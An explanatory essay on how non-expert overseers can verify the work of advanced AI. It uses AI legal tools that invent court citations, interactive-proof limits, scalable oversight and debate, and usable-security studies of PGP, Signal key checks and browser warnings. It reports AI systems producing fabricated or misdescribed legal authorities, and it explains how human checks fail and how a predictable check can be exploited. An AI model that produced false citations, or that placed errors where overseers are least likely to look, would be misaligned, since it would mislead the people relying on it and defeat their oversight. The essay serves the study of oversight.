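# Verification that non-experts can carry out in the oversight of advanced AI

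## When a sound check depends on the person who makes it

Human oversight of AI means that people monitor an AI system's work and step in when something is wrong. Most plans for it end with a person who must check an answer, a proposed action, an argument or a proof. In *Challenges of Human Oversight*, the report of a 2025 research seminar, Langer, Dachselt and colleagues write that the aim is to reduce risk by detecting errors, malfunctions and inadequate outputs. They say the person needs access to the relevant facts, power over the outcome, self-control, and intentions that fit the role. Articles 14 and 26 of the EU AI Act require this kind of oversight for high-risk systems, and make the organisations that deploy them responsible for choosing people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Of the four requirements in the seminar report, access to the facts is the hard one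 to meet when the AI's work lies outside the person's field.

A manager at a manufacturing company, for example, wants to end a supply contract two years early. The company's AI system writes a twelve-page legal analysis that cites thirty court decisions and concludes that the company may end the contract without penalty. The manager has no legal training, but she must accept the analysis or send it back. Under the company's procedure, she looks up each decision in a public database, finds the quoted passage, and confirms that it supports the sentence that relies on it. The software also puts a warning beside any citation it cannot match to a real decision, and company policy forbids accepting an analysis while a warning is open.

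The manager is the *overseer*, the person whose judgment the arrangement relies on. She is also a *non-expert*, an overseer who could not produce or fully assess the work she is checking. The word covers professionals outside their own field, so a tax lawyer reading an analysis of maritime law may be one too. A *verifier* is whoever or whatever carries out a check; here both the manager and the citation-matching software are verifiers. A check has *soundness* if a false claim cannot pass it, provided the verifier follows the procedure. (Many proofs of soundness allow a small, stated probability that a false claim gets through.)

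How well a check works in use is a separate, empirical question, and answering it takes two numbers. The first is the *catch rate*, the share of bad items that the check stops. The second is the number of *false alarms*, good items that the check flags as bad. Suppose 100 analyses reach the manager in a year and 20 of them are wrong. If she sends back 15 of the 20, and also 8 of the 80 good ones, her catch rate is 75% and she has raised 8 false alarms. If she rejected all 100, her catch rate would be 100%, but she would raise 80 false alarms and her check would be useless.

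The manager is invented, but her problem is common. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 article by Varun Magesh and colleagues, which found that leading AI legal research tools hallucinate (produce false or unsupported content) 17% to 33% of the time. The legal researcher Damien Charlotin keeps a database of court decisions about such content. It held about 712 decisions at the end of December 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025), and 2,184 by 10 October 2026, according to the AI vendor Vaquill (2026). The database covers only failures that a court noticed, so it can't show what share of failures are caught.

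The manager might understand three things. The first is the work itself, which here means enough contract law to see whether the argument holds. The second is the procedure, meaning which database to use, what counts as a match, and what to do about a warning. The third is what a passed check does and does not show. If all thirty decisions exist and contain the quoted words, the AI did not invent them. But a later ruling may have overturned one of them, the AI may have left out the most important decision, and the conclusion may be wrong.

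Even lawyers misunderstand what a passed check shows. *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case*, by the commentator Brinsa, describes a lawyer who learned that the quotations in his court filing did not exist. His corrected version dropped the quotation marks but still misdescribed the cases. He chaired his firm's AI subcommittee, and the firm had trained more than 200 employees. The cases were real, so all of them would have passed a check that they existed. According to UNC Law Library, one US state's courts now require filers to verify that their authorities "exist and are accurately cited", but looking up a name in a database confirms only that the case exists.

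Can a check keep a high catch rate, with few false alarms, when the overseer does not understand the work? If so, how much must she understand about the procedure and what a pass means? There is some reason for hope, because checking can be far easier than producing. Someone who could never find the prime factors of a 200-digit number can still check a proposed pair by having a computer multiply them. But proofs of soundness usually leave out whether a check is easy enough for a particular person on a given day.

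### What a proof of soundness takes for granted

Computer scientists have a well-developed theory of how a weak verifier can check claims made by a much stronger prover. In an *interactive proof*, the verifier questions the prover and accepts a claim only if the answers pass certain checks. Theorems limit the chance that the verifier accepts a false claim, whatever strategy the prover uses. But the verifier in the classical theory is an algorithm that executes every check correctly.

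Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, put a fallible person in the verifier's place. Let *q* be the highest probability that a false claim passes one check when the person carries it out correctly, and let *c* be the lowest probability that the person does carry it out correctly. To be sure of stopping a false claim, two things have to happen: the person executes the check (probability at least *c*) and the check exposes the fault (probability at least 1 − *q*). In the worst case a botched check always passes. A false claim therefore passes with probability at most

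1 − *c*(1 − *q*).

This equals *q*, the textbook guarantee, when *c* = 1, but it equals 1 when *c* = 0, which is no guarantee, however good the check is in theory.

Suppose one of the manager's thirty citations is fabricated and she has time to look up five, chosen at random. If she makes no mistakes, she has only a 5 in 30 chance of finding it, or about 17%. If she gets each look-up right nine times in ten, the chance falls to 15%. Looking up all thirty at that reliability raises it to 90%, and she can then improve it only by making fewer mistakes.

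Splitting a check into smaller pieces can make a false result less likely to pass. Zhang and colleagues give the example of checking a matrix product (the result of multiplying two large tables of numbers). A person who redoes the whole multiplication is using an exact method, with *q* = 0, but if the person gets it right only 93.8% of the time, a false result can pass up to 6.2% of the time. Five quick randomised checks, each of which might alone pass a wrong product half the time, lower that limit to 3.3%. However, a correct product must then pass all five rounds, so its guaranteed chance of acceptance drops from 93.8% to 91.1%. The manager faces the same problem. If she gets each look-up right 99% of the time, she completes thirty without a mistake only about 74% of the time, and a mistake on a good analysis can cause a false alarm.

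The reliability figures in the matrix example are assumptions. The simulations in the same paper used language models in both roles, so the paper does not measure *c* for real people, even though everything else depends on that number.

Two other assumptions are easier to miss. The first is that the verifier has a full description of the computation and is merely too weak to run it. *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) gives protocols for this case. Tasks without such a description remain open, including the manager's, since she could not write down the steps that lead from a contract to a correct legal opinion. The second assumption is that the human's judgments define what counts as correct. Zhang and colleagues point out that formal analyses of debate, a method in which two AIs argue for opposing answers and a judge picks one, make this assumption. Under that definition, a theorem about debate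 cannot account for the person's mistakes.

### People as parts of the protocol

Security engineers faced this problem long before AI made it urgent. Auguste Kerckhoffs, quoted in West (2008), wrote in 1883 that a cryptographic system must be easy to use and must not demand mental strain or knowledge of a long series of rules. In 1975 the computer scientists Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder included a similar requirement, *psychological acceptability*, among their eight principles for protecting information in computers. The interface should be easy enough to use that people routinely apply the protection correctly. The mechanism should also match the user's picture of what needs protecting, because someone who has to translate that picture into a very different language will make errors. The manager wants to know whether the advice is right, but her procedure has her check for database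 matches. Saltzer and Schroeder also warned that concentrating on mechanisms that are logically impossible to defeat can produce false confidence in the system as a whole.

Carl Ellison later supplied a way to analyse the problem. A network protocol is a set of rules by which computers exchange messages, and its designers treat what users do as outside it. Ellison's *ceremony*, presented in Shostack + Friends' *Ceremony Design and Analysis* (2007), is a protocol that includes people, the screens they read, the conversations they have and the objects they hand over. In the manager's case, the protocol matches citations against a database. The ceremony also includes how she reads the screen, the supplier who telephones while she is reading, and the colleague who tells her that the warnings are usually nothing.

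The change lets an analyst examine assumptions about users. *Towards a multidisciplinary framework for the design and analysis* points out that these assumptions often fail when real people use the system, which can then miss the security goals its protocol was designed to meet. Ellison went further, claiming that some secure protocols imply ceremonies that nobody can make secure. If he is right, training and interface design cannot make some oversight schemes secure, and it would be good to know which ones before relying on them. The study of whether people can and do use security measures correctly is called *usable security*. One of its founding results was that most participants in a 1999 test could not properly use PGP, an email encryption program with strong cryptography.

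### From noticing a warning to acting on it

A ceremony includes the person, but an analyst still needs some idea of where that person is likely to fail. Cranor's *A Framework for Reasoning About the Human in the Loop* (2008) offers a checklist for this, adapted from research on warning labels. The person receives a communication, such as a warning, notice, policy or piece of training, and has to get from there to the right behaviour. For example, if the AI has invented the decision it cites on page nine and the software has correctly put a warning beside it, the person still has to respond correctly to the warning.

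The manager first has to notice the warning and attend to it long enough to take it in. She is reading quickly and the telephone is ringing. She has also seen forty such warnings this month, and the repetition has weakened her response, an effect called *habituation*. Cranor also lists interference here, meaning anything that stops the signal from arriving as intended, whether by accident or because of an attacker. For example, a citation in a format that the software skips would never trigger a warning.

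Next she has to understand the message. "Authority not matched" might mean that the decision does not exist, but she could take it for a formatting problem. Even if she understands it, she also has to know what to do about it, which she may have learned in a training session eight months ago. If the session covered only invented cases, she may not recognise the same danger in a real case with an invented quotation.

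She then has to want to act. If earlier warnings were false alarms, she has some reason to discount this one, and the contract's deadline may also discourage her from acting. She also has to be able to act. Cranor added capability to the older model because some security failures happen when people are asked to do things they can't, such as memorising dozens of random passwords. A non-expert may likewise be unable to judge whether a passage supports a legal argument. Lack of time also limits capability. *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared*, a Law360 report, covers a Delaware case in which a local lawyer said he had received a brief with AI-generated authorities at the last minute. He still took responsibility for its errors.

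The action itself comes last, and here Cranor borrows the psychologist James Reason's distinction between slips, lapses and mistakes. The manager makes a slip if she opens a different decision with a similar name, and a lapse if she means to return to page nine but forgets. She makes a mistake if she asks the same AI whether the decision is real and accepts its yes, because that plan could not have worked even if she carried it out perfectly. Cranor adds that correct behaviour can still be predictable, which an adversary can exploit. If the manager always looks up the first five citations, an adversary can put a false one further down.

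Any one of these failures is enough to let the invented decision through, even when the software has flagged it. As a rough illustration, if the chain is reduced to five stages (noticing, understanding, knowing what to do, choosing to do it, doing it correctly) and the manager has an independent 90% chance of succeeding at each, she gets through all five about 59% of the time (0.9⁵). If the software flags 95% of invented decisions, about 56% are caught in the end, and perfect software would raise that only to 59%.

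The 90% success rate for each stage is made up, and the assumption that stages fail independently is doubtful. A tired manager may fail at several stages on the same occasion. Her overall success rate would be 90% if all her failures fell on the same occasions and 50% if they never overlapped. Cranor calls the framework a checklist and warns against reading it as a strictly linear process, since people skip and repeat steps. Multiplying the rates still helps correct the habit of judging a check by its strongest component.

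Cranor first recommends removing the person from any decision that software can make better. The company could block any analysis with an unmatched citation, so that nobody would need to notice a warning. The manager would still have to judge whether the decisions support the argument, which software handles less well and which she is least equipped to judge. Hiring an expert would not fully solve this problem. Cranor notes that experts understand complicated instructions better but are also more likely to second-guess a warning and conclude, sometimes wrongly, that the risk is small.

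### Overseers weaker than the system they check

With ordinary software, a company that doubted its manager could usually find someone else who understood the work. That becomes harder as AI systems improve, and once they surpass human abilities, everyone is a non-expert, including the people who built them. *Scalable oversight* refers to methods that help a weaker judge supervise a more capable AI. *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (2026) describes the aim as reliable supervision even when the task or the model exceeds the human judge's capabilities.

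On some tasks, the typical human checker is already less accurate than an AI. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, a Google DeepMind study, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) had people and an AI system judge whether 1,918 AI-written sentences were factually accurate. The AI rater was right 87.7% of the time and the human raters 75.1%. The people came from an online recruitment pool filtered for general competence but not tested for fact-checking skill, so we can infer little from the gap about professional fact-checkers, though these raters are a fair stand-in for the manager.

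Figures like these make *deference* tempting, which means accepting the AI's answer without assessing it because the AI is usually right. If people and the AI made their errors independently, the AI would be right about 70% of the time when it disagreed with a person about a sentence. A person who knew only this would do best to adopt the AI's verdict every time. That would raise the person's accuracy from 75.1% to 87.7%, but the person would catch none of the AI's errors.

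## Email encryption and the checking of keys

Encrypted email was an early case of a sound method of verification that depended on non-experts. Since 1999, researchers have watched ordinary people try to use it. Much of the trouble they recorded comes from users having to determine whether a cryptographic key belongs to the person named on it.

### Two keys and a directory

In public-key encryption, each person has two mathematically linked keys. Alice publishes her public key and keeps her private key secret. Anyone can encrypt a message to her with the public key, and only the private key will decrypt it. *Introducing Automatic Key Verification* (Yen, 2026) compares the public key to the address of a locked mailbox and the private key to the key that opens it. Alice can also sign a message with her private key, and anyone with her public key can confirm that she signed it and that nobody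 has altered it since.

To send Alice an encrypted email, Bob needs her public key, which he usually gets from a directory. Suppose an attacker, Mallory, controls the directory and gives Bob her own public key under Alice's name. Bob encrypts his message with that key. Mallory decrypts the message, reads it, encrypts it again with Alice's real key and sends it on. Neither Alice nor Bob notices, and the encryption has worked correctly at every step. To rule out this *man-in-the-middle attack*, Bob has to confirm the key with Alice by some route that Mallory doesn't control, such as meeting in person, or rely on somebody else who has confirmed it.

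### The 1999 test of PGP

In *Why Johnny Can't Encrypt*, Whitten and Tygar (1999) chose to study PGP (Pretty Good Privacy) 5.0 because its interface was good by the ordinary standards of consumer software. They suspected that those standards were not enough for security, and evidence that people couldn't use even a well-designed program safely would support this.

"Why Johnny Can't Encrypt" defines security software as usable if the people expected to use it reliably learn which security tasks they need to perform, can work out how to perform them, don't make dangerous errors, and are comfortable enough with the interface to keep using it. The condition about dangerous errors matters most here, because someone can find a program quick and pleasant and still send a secret unprotected.

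Whitten and Tygar then named five properties that make security hard to design. The *unmotivated user* property is that security is a secondary goal. People sit down to send email, and they readily assume that the protection is working. The *abstraction* property is that managing security means managing abstract rules about access, which programmers take for granted and many other people find alien. The *lack of feedback* property is that the state of a security system is hard to summarise, and since only the user knows what she wants, the software can do little to alert her to mistakes. The *barn door* property is that once a secret has been exposed, even briefly, nobody can be sure that an attacker hasn't read it. The *weakest link* property is that an attacker needs only one error, so the user can't learn by exploring at random, as she might with a spreadsheet.

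The manager with the supply contract faces some of the same conditions. Her goal is to end the contract, and checking citations is a chore along the way. If she discovers that a cited decision was invented only after she has sent the notice of termination, it may be too late.

Whitten and Tygar next went through PGP themselves, considering how a novice would interpret each step. The program used pictures of keys and locks. Because an ordinary lock opens and closes with the same key, users might expect to be able to decrypt anything they had encrypted. The icon for signing was a quill pen, which did not show that signing uses the private key. A single button both decrypted messages and verified signatures, and users could take "verify" to mean checking that decryption had worked.

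PGP gave each key a "validity" rating, for how sure the user was that it belonged to the named person, and a "trust" rating, for how far the user relied on its owner to vouch for other people's keys. PGP also set validity automatically by counting signatures from sufficiently trusted keys, but users would learn this only by reading the manual very carefully. Someone who gave the two words their everyday meanings might adjust a trust rating and unknowingly change which keys PGP treated as valid. Whitten and Tygar proposed taking both ratings off the opening screen. They argued that most people wanted protection from eavesdroppers and would trust whatever keys they acquired. They knew the proposal would alarm some security experts, because it more or less gives up on having novices check keys.

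For the laboratory test, the researchers recruited twelve experienced email users, aged 20 to 49, none of whom could describe the difference between public and private key cryptography. Each participant played the coordinator of a political campaign and had 90 minutes to send a secret itinerary, signed and encrypted, to five team members. The researchers taught the participants the email program beforehand, gave them the manuals, and answered their emails as the team members.

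Four of the twelve succeeded. Three sent the secret unencrypted. Two of them realised this immediately, but the third seemed to believe that the encryption had happened invisibly, and he never worked out how to encrypt anything.

Most of the other failures came from misunderstanding the two keys. Of the eleven people who managed to encrypt, seven used only their own public keys, so the team couldn't read their messages. Only two of these seven recovered in time, after fairly explicit hints by email. Another participant generated a new key pair for each team member and encrypted the secret with those.

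The senders found out about these errors because recipients wrote back to complain, but a false key would prompt no such complaint. Eight participants fetched the team's keys from a public server, and only three of the eight showed any concern about whether to trust the keys. One of the three noticed that all the other keys were signed with the campaign manager's key and took that as sufficient, although the manager's key was on the same server. None of the three used PGP's validity and trust labels. The researchers planted no false keys, so the success rate of four in twelve measures whether people could operate the encryption, not how often they would catch a swapped key.

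### Better software and the same mistake

*Why Johnny Still Can't Encrypt* (Sheng, Broderick and colleagues, 2006) recounts computer scientist Simson Garfinkel's view that the fault lay with PGP's model of certification, in which users vouch for one another's keys, rather than with its interface. In 2005 Garfinkel and Robert Miller tested an alternative called key continuity management. The software accepts the first key it receives from a correspondent, remembers it, and alerts the user if a different key turns up later. Nobody has to certify keys, but the scheme offers no protection if the first key is false. The prototype made novices less likely to fall for impersonation overall, but attacks from addresses they had never seen before still worked.

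Version 9 of PGP automated more of the work, creating and distributing keys semi-automatically and encrypting and decrypting messages in the background. Sheng and colleagues ran a pilot test of it with six novices. All six could decrypt messages, because the program did it for them, but none managed to verify a key, encrypt a message or sign one. While they were writing a message, the screen did not show whether it would be encrypted, and they got no notice if it was sent unencrypted. They kept using the email program's own encryption buttons instead of PGP's. The researchers also sent text made to look like an automatically decrypted message, and two of five people could not pick out the legitimate emails. Six people are too few for a reliable rate, but the missing feedback was a design fault that would have affected any user.

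Nine years later, Ruoti, Andersen and colleagues (2015), in *Why Johnny Still, Still Can't Encrypt*, tested Mailvelope, a browser extension that adds PGP to webmail. They recruited ten pairs of students who already knew each other, put them in separate rooms, and asked them to exchange tax information. Nine pairs failed. Seven pairs, including the one that eventually succeeded, encrypted a message with the sender's own public key, which was also the most common mistake in the 1999 study. One participant exported his private key and emailed it to his friend together with the password. The successful pair took the full 45 minutes and was the only one with a member who had previously learned about public-key cryptography.

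The same group got very different results with Private WebMail, a tool that manages the keys itself. In *Helping Johnny Understand and Avoid Mistakes*, Ruoti, Andersen and colleagues (2015) used the tool to test their earlier idea that people understand encryption better and make fewer mistakes if they can see it happen. In the automatic version, one click encrypted and sent the message. In the manual version, the first click turned the message into scrambled text on the screen, and a second click sent it. The researchers randomly assigned people to the two versions and analysed the results of 51.

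Seeing the scrambled text made no detectable difference. On the System Usability Scale, a ten-question survey scored from 0 to 100, the automatic version averaged 79.1 and the manual version 81.1. Mailvelope had scored 34.5. In the automatic group, 85% knew who could read an encrypted message, compared with 83% in the manual group. Across both groups, participants sent sensitive information unencrypted in 6 of 306 tasks (2%).

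The paper's claim that both versions performed "equally well" is too strong when applied to users' understanding and mistakes, because the study had too few participants. By the paper's own calculation, detecting a ten-point difference in either would have taken 774. Both versions also managed keys for the user, so the experiment compared two ways of showing encryption without testing the harder task of key management. It didn't include an attack either. Still, almost all participants used the tool safely, although only 63% knew that it confirmed who had sent a message.

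When a service manages users' keys, they don't have to check the keys themselves, but they do have to trust whoever runs the service. In their Mailvelope paper, Ruoti and colleagues count the original Private WebMail study among attempts at *key escrow*, in which a third party holds users' keys, and they say that such systems are less secure than traditional PGP.

### Comparing safety numbers

Messaging apps such as Signal and WhatsApp made a similar trade-off, though they leave the private keys on users' phones. The app creates the keys, fetches contacts' public keys from the company's server and encrypts every message automatically. Bob still depends on the server to give him the right key for Alice. To check the key, he can use Signal's *safety number*, a long number that should be the same on both phones. He and Alice can compare the digits, or one can scan a code on the other's screen.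 They need to do this in person or through another channel they trust.

In *When SIGNAL hits the Fan*, Schröder, Huber and colleagues (2016) staged a man-in-the-middle attack on 28 computer science students. The version of Signal they used displayed the two people's keys but gave no instructions for comparing them. The attack blocked messages until the student dealt with an alert about the contact's new key, so every student noticed that something had happened. The study's instructions asked the students to verify the contact and said that he would come into the room if they wanted him to.

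Seven of the 28 participants compared the keys correctly. Thirteen of the others wrongly believed they had verified the contact. Six of these thought that accepting the new key verified him, which is the opposite of what they needed to do. Four met the contact or questioned him without comparing keys, and one asked him whether he thought the chat was secure. Three of the seven who saw the mismatch attributed it to a malfunctioning app. The detection rate was therefore at most 25%, even though the participants had more technical background than most users and were explicitly told to check.

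Students who understood the danger did not always carry out the check. Eight students neither compared the keys nor believed they had verified the contact, and five of them explicitly suspected a man-in-the-middle attack.

In *Is that you, Alice?*, Vaziripour, Wu and colleagues (2017) had pairs of friends use WhatsApp, Viber and Facebook Messenger to send a credit card number. All 36 pairs knew that they had to make sure they were talking to their friend and that nobody else could read the messages. Twelve pairs got no further guidance, and they completed the key check in 14% of attempts. Most relied on a friend's voice or face, or asked questions that only the friend could answer, and one pair switched to Korean. These are sensible ways to recognise a friend, but they don't test the key. In a man-in-the-middle attack, the real friend is on the other end, and the attacker can pass the questions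 and answers along.

The other 24 pairs first read six short slides. The slides explained that a hacker could intercept traffic, that the apps assign keys, and that both friends should see the same key, but didn't show how to find it. Success rose to 79%. That figure includes pairs who sent the key through the chat they were supposed to be testing, where an attacker could replace it with the one the other person expects. Vaziripour and colleagues list sending the key this way as less secure. The success rate was at most 61% when counting only comparisons made in person, by a separate call or through Viber's built-in call.

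Viber did best, with 23 of 24 pairs succeeding, because it showed the key only after the friends had started a call. They therefore didn't need to work out which channel was safe. Finding and completing the check took about eleven minutes on average across the three apps. *Action Needed! Helping Users Find and Complete the Authentication Ceremony in Signal* (Vaziripour, Wu and colleagues, 2018), a follow-up with 30 pairs, added prompts to Signal and simplified the procedure. People finished faster, but many remained unsure what the check was for.

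Checking keys is inconvenient even for experts. *On the difficulties of performing authentication ceremonies*, from innovations-report, describes how the security researcher Fassl spent several months trying to check keys with all of his contacts. He found the planning hardest, since he had to meet each person and find a way to bring up the check in conversation.

People who skip the manual key check may be making a reasonable choice. Herzberg, Leibowitz and colleagues (2021), in *Secure Messaging Authentication Ceremonies Are Broken*, warn that anyone who hasn't done the check is vulnerable to a hacked or malicious server. But they knew of no attack on a widely used messaging app that had succeeded by subverting the key server. Successful attackers had used other methods, such as intercepting the text-message codes that Telegram used to verify accounts. The check takes time and the danger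 to most users is remote, although a journalist or dissident might weigh it differently.

### Teaching the user or removing the task

This record may mean that users need a better mental model of how encryption works. Whitten and Tygar concluded roughly this, and recommended finding the smallest accurate model and teaching it quickly. Users were still making the own-key mistake in 2015, as they had in 1999, which supports this view. The one Mailvelope pair that succeeded also supports it, though a single pair is weak evidence.

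The messaging studies fit this reading less well. Computer science students failed at the comparison, including some who had guessed what the attack was. The six slides taught little more than a rule, and Vaziripour and colleagues could not tell whether participants connected the check with the security it provides, but the success rate still rose more than fivefold. Of the three things the manager might understand (the work, the procedure, and what a pass means), the procedure seems to have accounted for most of the improvement. Knowing the procedure was not enough when people had to choose a channel, and Viber's design made that choice for them.

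The other reading is that designers should take the task away from users. The best evidence for it is Private WebMail and the messaging apps, which people with a poor understanding of encryption use without trouble. The main counterexample is PGP 9, which automated the encryption but gave people no way to see whether it was on, and still left them to verify the keys.

The second reading has more support, provided that the software shows people what it has and hasn't done. The evidence is limited, because the studies were short, took place in laboratories, mostly used students, and never compared thorough teaching with full automation. But comparing two long numbers takes no human judgment, so there is little reason to involve a person if software can obtain both numbers. The obstacle was that Bob's phone relied on the server for Alice's key and had no independent way to check it.

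### Letting phones check a shared log

A *key transparency log* avoids that obstacle. The server keeps a record of every key it has assigned to every account, adding new entries at the end and never changing old ones. In Yen's analogy, a post office clerk writes each change of address in permanent marker in a public ledger, and publishes a new index with every page. When Bob's phone looks up Alice, it repeatedly halves the range of pages left to search, so even in a ledger of a billion pages it examines only about 30. Alice's phone regularly looks up her own entry and checks the same pages.

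Alice's phone is well suited to monitoring her entry in the log because it created her keys and already has the correct ones to compare against. Twenty people who all write to one another would need 190 separate comparisons to check every pair by hand. With a log, each phone can monitor its owner's entry, and nobody has to meet to compare keys.

The scheme fails if the server shows Alice the true ledger and Bob a false one. Independent auditors are meant to prevent this by following the ledger as it grows, confirming that each new version only adds to the last, and signing it. An auditor signs only one version of each page, so the server can't get valid signatures for two conflicting ledgers. The identifiers in the ledger are scrambled, so the auditors never see anyone's phone number.

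These logs are now in ordinary use. Meta's *Key transparency comes to Messenger* (2025) announced one for Messenger's encrypted chats in November 2025, and Signal announced its own on 11 August 2026. Signal's app requires recent signatures from three auditors (Trail of Bits, 2026). The security company Trail of Bits runs one, Cloudflare runs another, and Signal runs the third. A user opens a contact's profile and taps a button, and a green tick appears if the check succeeds.

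The tick means that Bob has the same key for Alice's account as everybody else sees, not that Alice is the person using the account. If Mallory has taken over the account completely, the log will contain Mallory's key. Auditors can't help with this, because they can check that the log is consistent but not whether an entry is true. They would sign a false entry that had been added in the proper way, and Alice's phone would have to detect that the key isn't hers.

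Detection can also come late. According to Trail of Bits, a fully malicious server could show different people different logs for up to a week before their apps began to warn them. By then Mallory may have read a week of messages, another example of Whitten and Tygar's barn door problem.

Users still have to handle the hardest cases themselves. If Bob's phone finds that Alice's key has changed, the most likely explanation is innocent, but Yen notes that an attack would look identical, so Bob has to ask Alice through some other channel. If Alice's phone finds a key that it doesn't recognise, or can't verify the log, the app shows her a message that automatic verification is "currently unavailable", which she might also see for harmless reasons. Signal's *What is Automatic Key Verification?* lists a contact's change of phone number as one situation in which the feature can stop working, and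 recommends comparing safety numbers by hand when that happens. A user under attack could therefore end up doing the same comparison that 21 of 28 computer science students got wrong, with less practice than before because the software normally does it.

Somebody also has to check the auditors. Trail of Bits wrote its own auditing software from the specification, so that a bug in Signal's version would be less likely to affect both. It has published the code and takes no payment from Signal. A programmer can inspect that code, but most people who see the green tick will have to trust that the auditors are honest and competent. Anyone who would rather not trust them can turn the feature off and go back to comparing numbers by hand.

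## Browser warnings and padlocks

Web browsers check keys automatically too. When someone visits a site whose address begins with "https", the site sends the browser a *certificate*, in which an organisation called a certificate authority vouches that a particular key belongs to that address. The browser checks the certificate and encrypts the connection. If the check fails, the browser usually shows a full-page warning and lets the user decide whether to go on.

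A failed check can mean a man-in-the-middle attack. *Improving SSL Warnings*, a 2015 paper by Felt, Ainslie and colleagues, mostly Google staff, mentions Syrians who saw certificate warnings when the country's telecom ministry allegedly attacked Facebook users. (SSL is an old name for the protocol behind HTTPS.) But the check also fails when a site's owner lets a certificate expire, signs one without an outside authority, or uses one issued for a different address. A wifi network's login page can also make it fail. The browser usually can't tell these cases from an attack, so it lets the user decide whether to continue.

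According to Felt and colleagues, a user needs to know three things to decide well whether to proceed past a warning. The danger is on the network between her computer and the site, so she should ask whether she trusts the network, such as an airport's wifi, not whether the site is honest. The data at risk is everything the site holds about her, but not the files on her computer. Banks rarely misconfigure their sites, so a warning at a bank's address is more alarming than the same warning on a hobbyist's page.

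### Why most warnings are false alarms

Suppose an attacker intercepts one visit in 10,000. The browser warns about every attack, but it also warns by mistake on 1% of ordinary visits. In a million visits, it will warn about 100 attacks and raise 9,999 false alarms on the other 999,900 visits. Only 100 of the 10,099 warnings, or about one in 101, are real. A user who ignores every warning will be right about 99% of them but will fall for every attack.

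Fewer false alarms would make the browser's warnings more reliable. If it warned by mistake on only 0.01% of ordinary visits, about half of its warnings would be real. Better detection would not help, because the browser already catches every attack. The rate of attacks matters just as much as the rate of false alarms. Suppose one in 100 of the citations that reach the manager is invented, and her software flags all the invented ones and 1% of the genuine ones. About half of her warnings are then real, although her software makes mistakes at the same rate as the browser in the first example.

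These figures are made up, but the real ones may have been worse. Herley (2009), in *So Long, And No Thanks for the Externalities*, concluded that, to a good approximation, 100% of certificate errors were false positives, and he knew of no evidence that a certificate error had ever saved anyone from harm. Phishing sites, which imitate real sites to steal passwords, almost never used certificates at the time, so they set off no warnings. Some warnings are correct, as in the attack in Syria two years later, but nobody has a good count of them.

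Browsers also warn about phishing sites and sites that spread malware, using a list that Google maintains. These warnings are very rarely false alarms, so users have good reason to obey them.

### How often people click through

Early laboratory studies suggested that people ignore most browser warnings. In a 2009 study, 55% to 100% of participants continued past a certificate warning, depending on the browser and the site. When other researchers repeated the study, more than 40% of participants said the laboratory setting had influenced them, because they felt safe there or wanted to finish the task.

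Akhawe and Felt (2013), in *Alice in Warningland*, studied ordinary browsing instead. They recorded 25,405,944 warnings, mostly in May and June 2013, using statistics that Firefox and Chrome collect from some of their users. The *click-through rate* is the share of warnings that users dismiss to continue.

| Warning | Firefox | Chrome |
|---|---|---|
| Malware | 7.2% | 23.2% |
| Phishing | 9.1% | 18.0% |
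| Certificate | 33.0% | 70.2% |

Five of the six warnings therefore stopped most of the users who saw them, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that nobody pays attention. Firefox's certificate figure is the least reliable because it comes from only about 11,000 warnings, shown to people running a test version of the browser.

The large gap between the browsers on certificate warnings has several possible causes. Getting past the warning took three clicks in Firefox and one in Chrome, but Akhawe and Felt doubt that this mattered much, because Chrome's malware and phishing warnings took more clicks than Firefox's and people still dismissed them more often. Chrome also did not let users past certificate errors on some important sites, such as PayPal, and the click-through rate leaves those cases out. That omission could explain up to 15 of the 37 percentage points. Firefox also remembered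 a user's decision about a site, while Chrome asked again on every visit. Someone who turns back from one faulty site and visits a second one nine times has a click-through rate of 50% in Firefox and 90% in Chrome. The design of the warning had some effect too. When Google briefly showed Chrome users a version of the Firefox warning, the share who obeyed rose to 44%.

Users reacted to the content of a warning when they could see it. Chrome's warnings gave the reason for the error in their main text, and people dismissed 81.8% of those about an unrecognised issuer and 57.4% of those about an expired certificate. Unrecognised issuers were also the most common problem, and people dismissed those warnings faster, about half within 1.7 seconds, compared with 2.7 seconds for expired certificates. Akhawe and Felt take this as a sign of fatigue. They also suggest that an expired certificate may surprise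 people because the site worked before.

Technical skill did not seem to help. Linux users dismissed 34.8% of Firefox's phishing warnings and Windows users 8.9%, although Linux gives no extra protection against phishing. Akhawe and Felt assumed, without testing it, that Linux users are more skilled, but the result fits Cranor's observation that experts are more likely to second-guess a warning.

None of these rates measures how often people made a mistake. The researchers could not tell which certificate warnings were real, and someone who clicks past a warning about her own company's badly configured server has not made a mistake.

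### Obeying a warning without understanding it

Google then tried to write a better certificate warning. Felt and colleagues wanted users to understand the danger and, failing that, to stay away from the site rather than click through, which they called *adherence*. The old Chrome warning referred to a certificate "issued by an entity that is not trusted". The new one was titled "Your connection is not private" and had a single sentence warning that attackers might be trying to steal information such as passwords, messages or credit cards.

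The researchers tested comprehension with one-question surveys on websites, collecting 7,537 answers to compare the new text with that of four existing browsers. One question asked what might happen if the reader ignored the error while checking email, and offered two answers: the computer might get malware, or a hacker might read the email. With the new text, 49.2% correctly chose the hacker, compared with 37.7% for Chrome's old text and the 50% expected from random guessing.

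Another question was what a hacker could see if the reader ignored the error on Bank of America's site. Only 18% correctly chose bank statements alone, with both the old text and the new. Most thought everything was at risk, including the documents on their own computers, a mistake that errs towards caution. People were better at judging when a warning was likely to be real. With either text, they thought a hacker was more likely to succeed while they were paying bills than while they were watching films.

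The new warning also had a new layout. A bright blue button led back to safety, and the link for continuing was plain grey text that appeared only after a click on "Advanced". Felt and colleagues call this *opinionated design*, because the page's appearance promotes one of the choices. They randomly assigned users of Chrome's test versions to different warnings and recorded more than 4,000 viewings of each. Adherence was 30.9% with the old warning, 32.1% with the new words in the old layout, and 58.3% with the new words in the new layout.

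The layout therefore accounted for nearly all of the increase in adherence. When Google released the new warning to everyone, adherence rose from 37% to 62%, and several months later it was still 61%. Each figure is based on more than 20 million warnings.

Many more people obeyed the warning, but there was little sign that they understood it any better. Suppose that people in the earlier example of a million visits treat real and false warnings alike. At 37% adherence, they escape 37 of the 100 attacks and abandon about 3,700 harmless visits. At 62%, they escape 62 attacks and abandon about 6,200 harmless visits. With the new design, people therefore abandon about 100 more harmless visits for each additional attack they avoid. That ratio would improve only if users understood the warnings better or the browser raised fewer false alarms.

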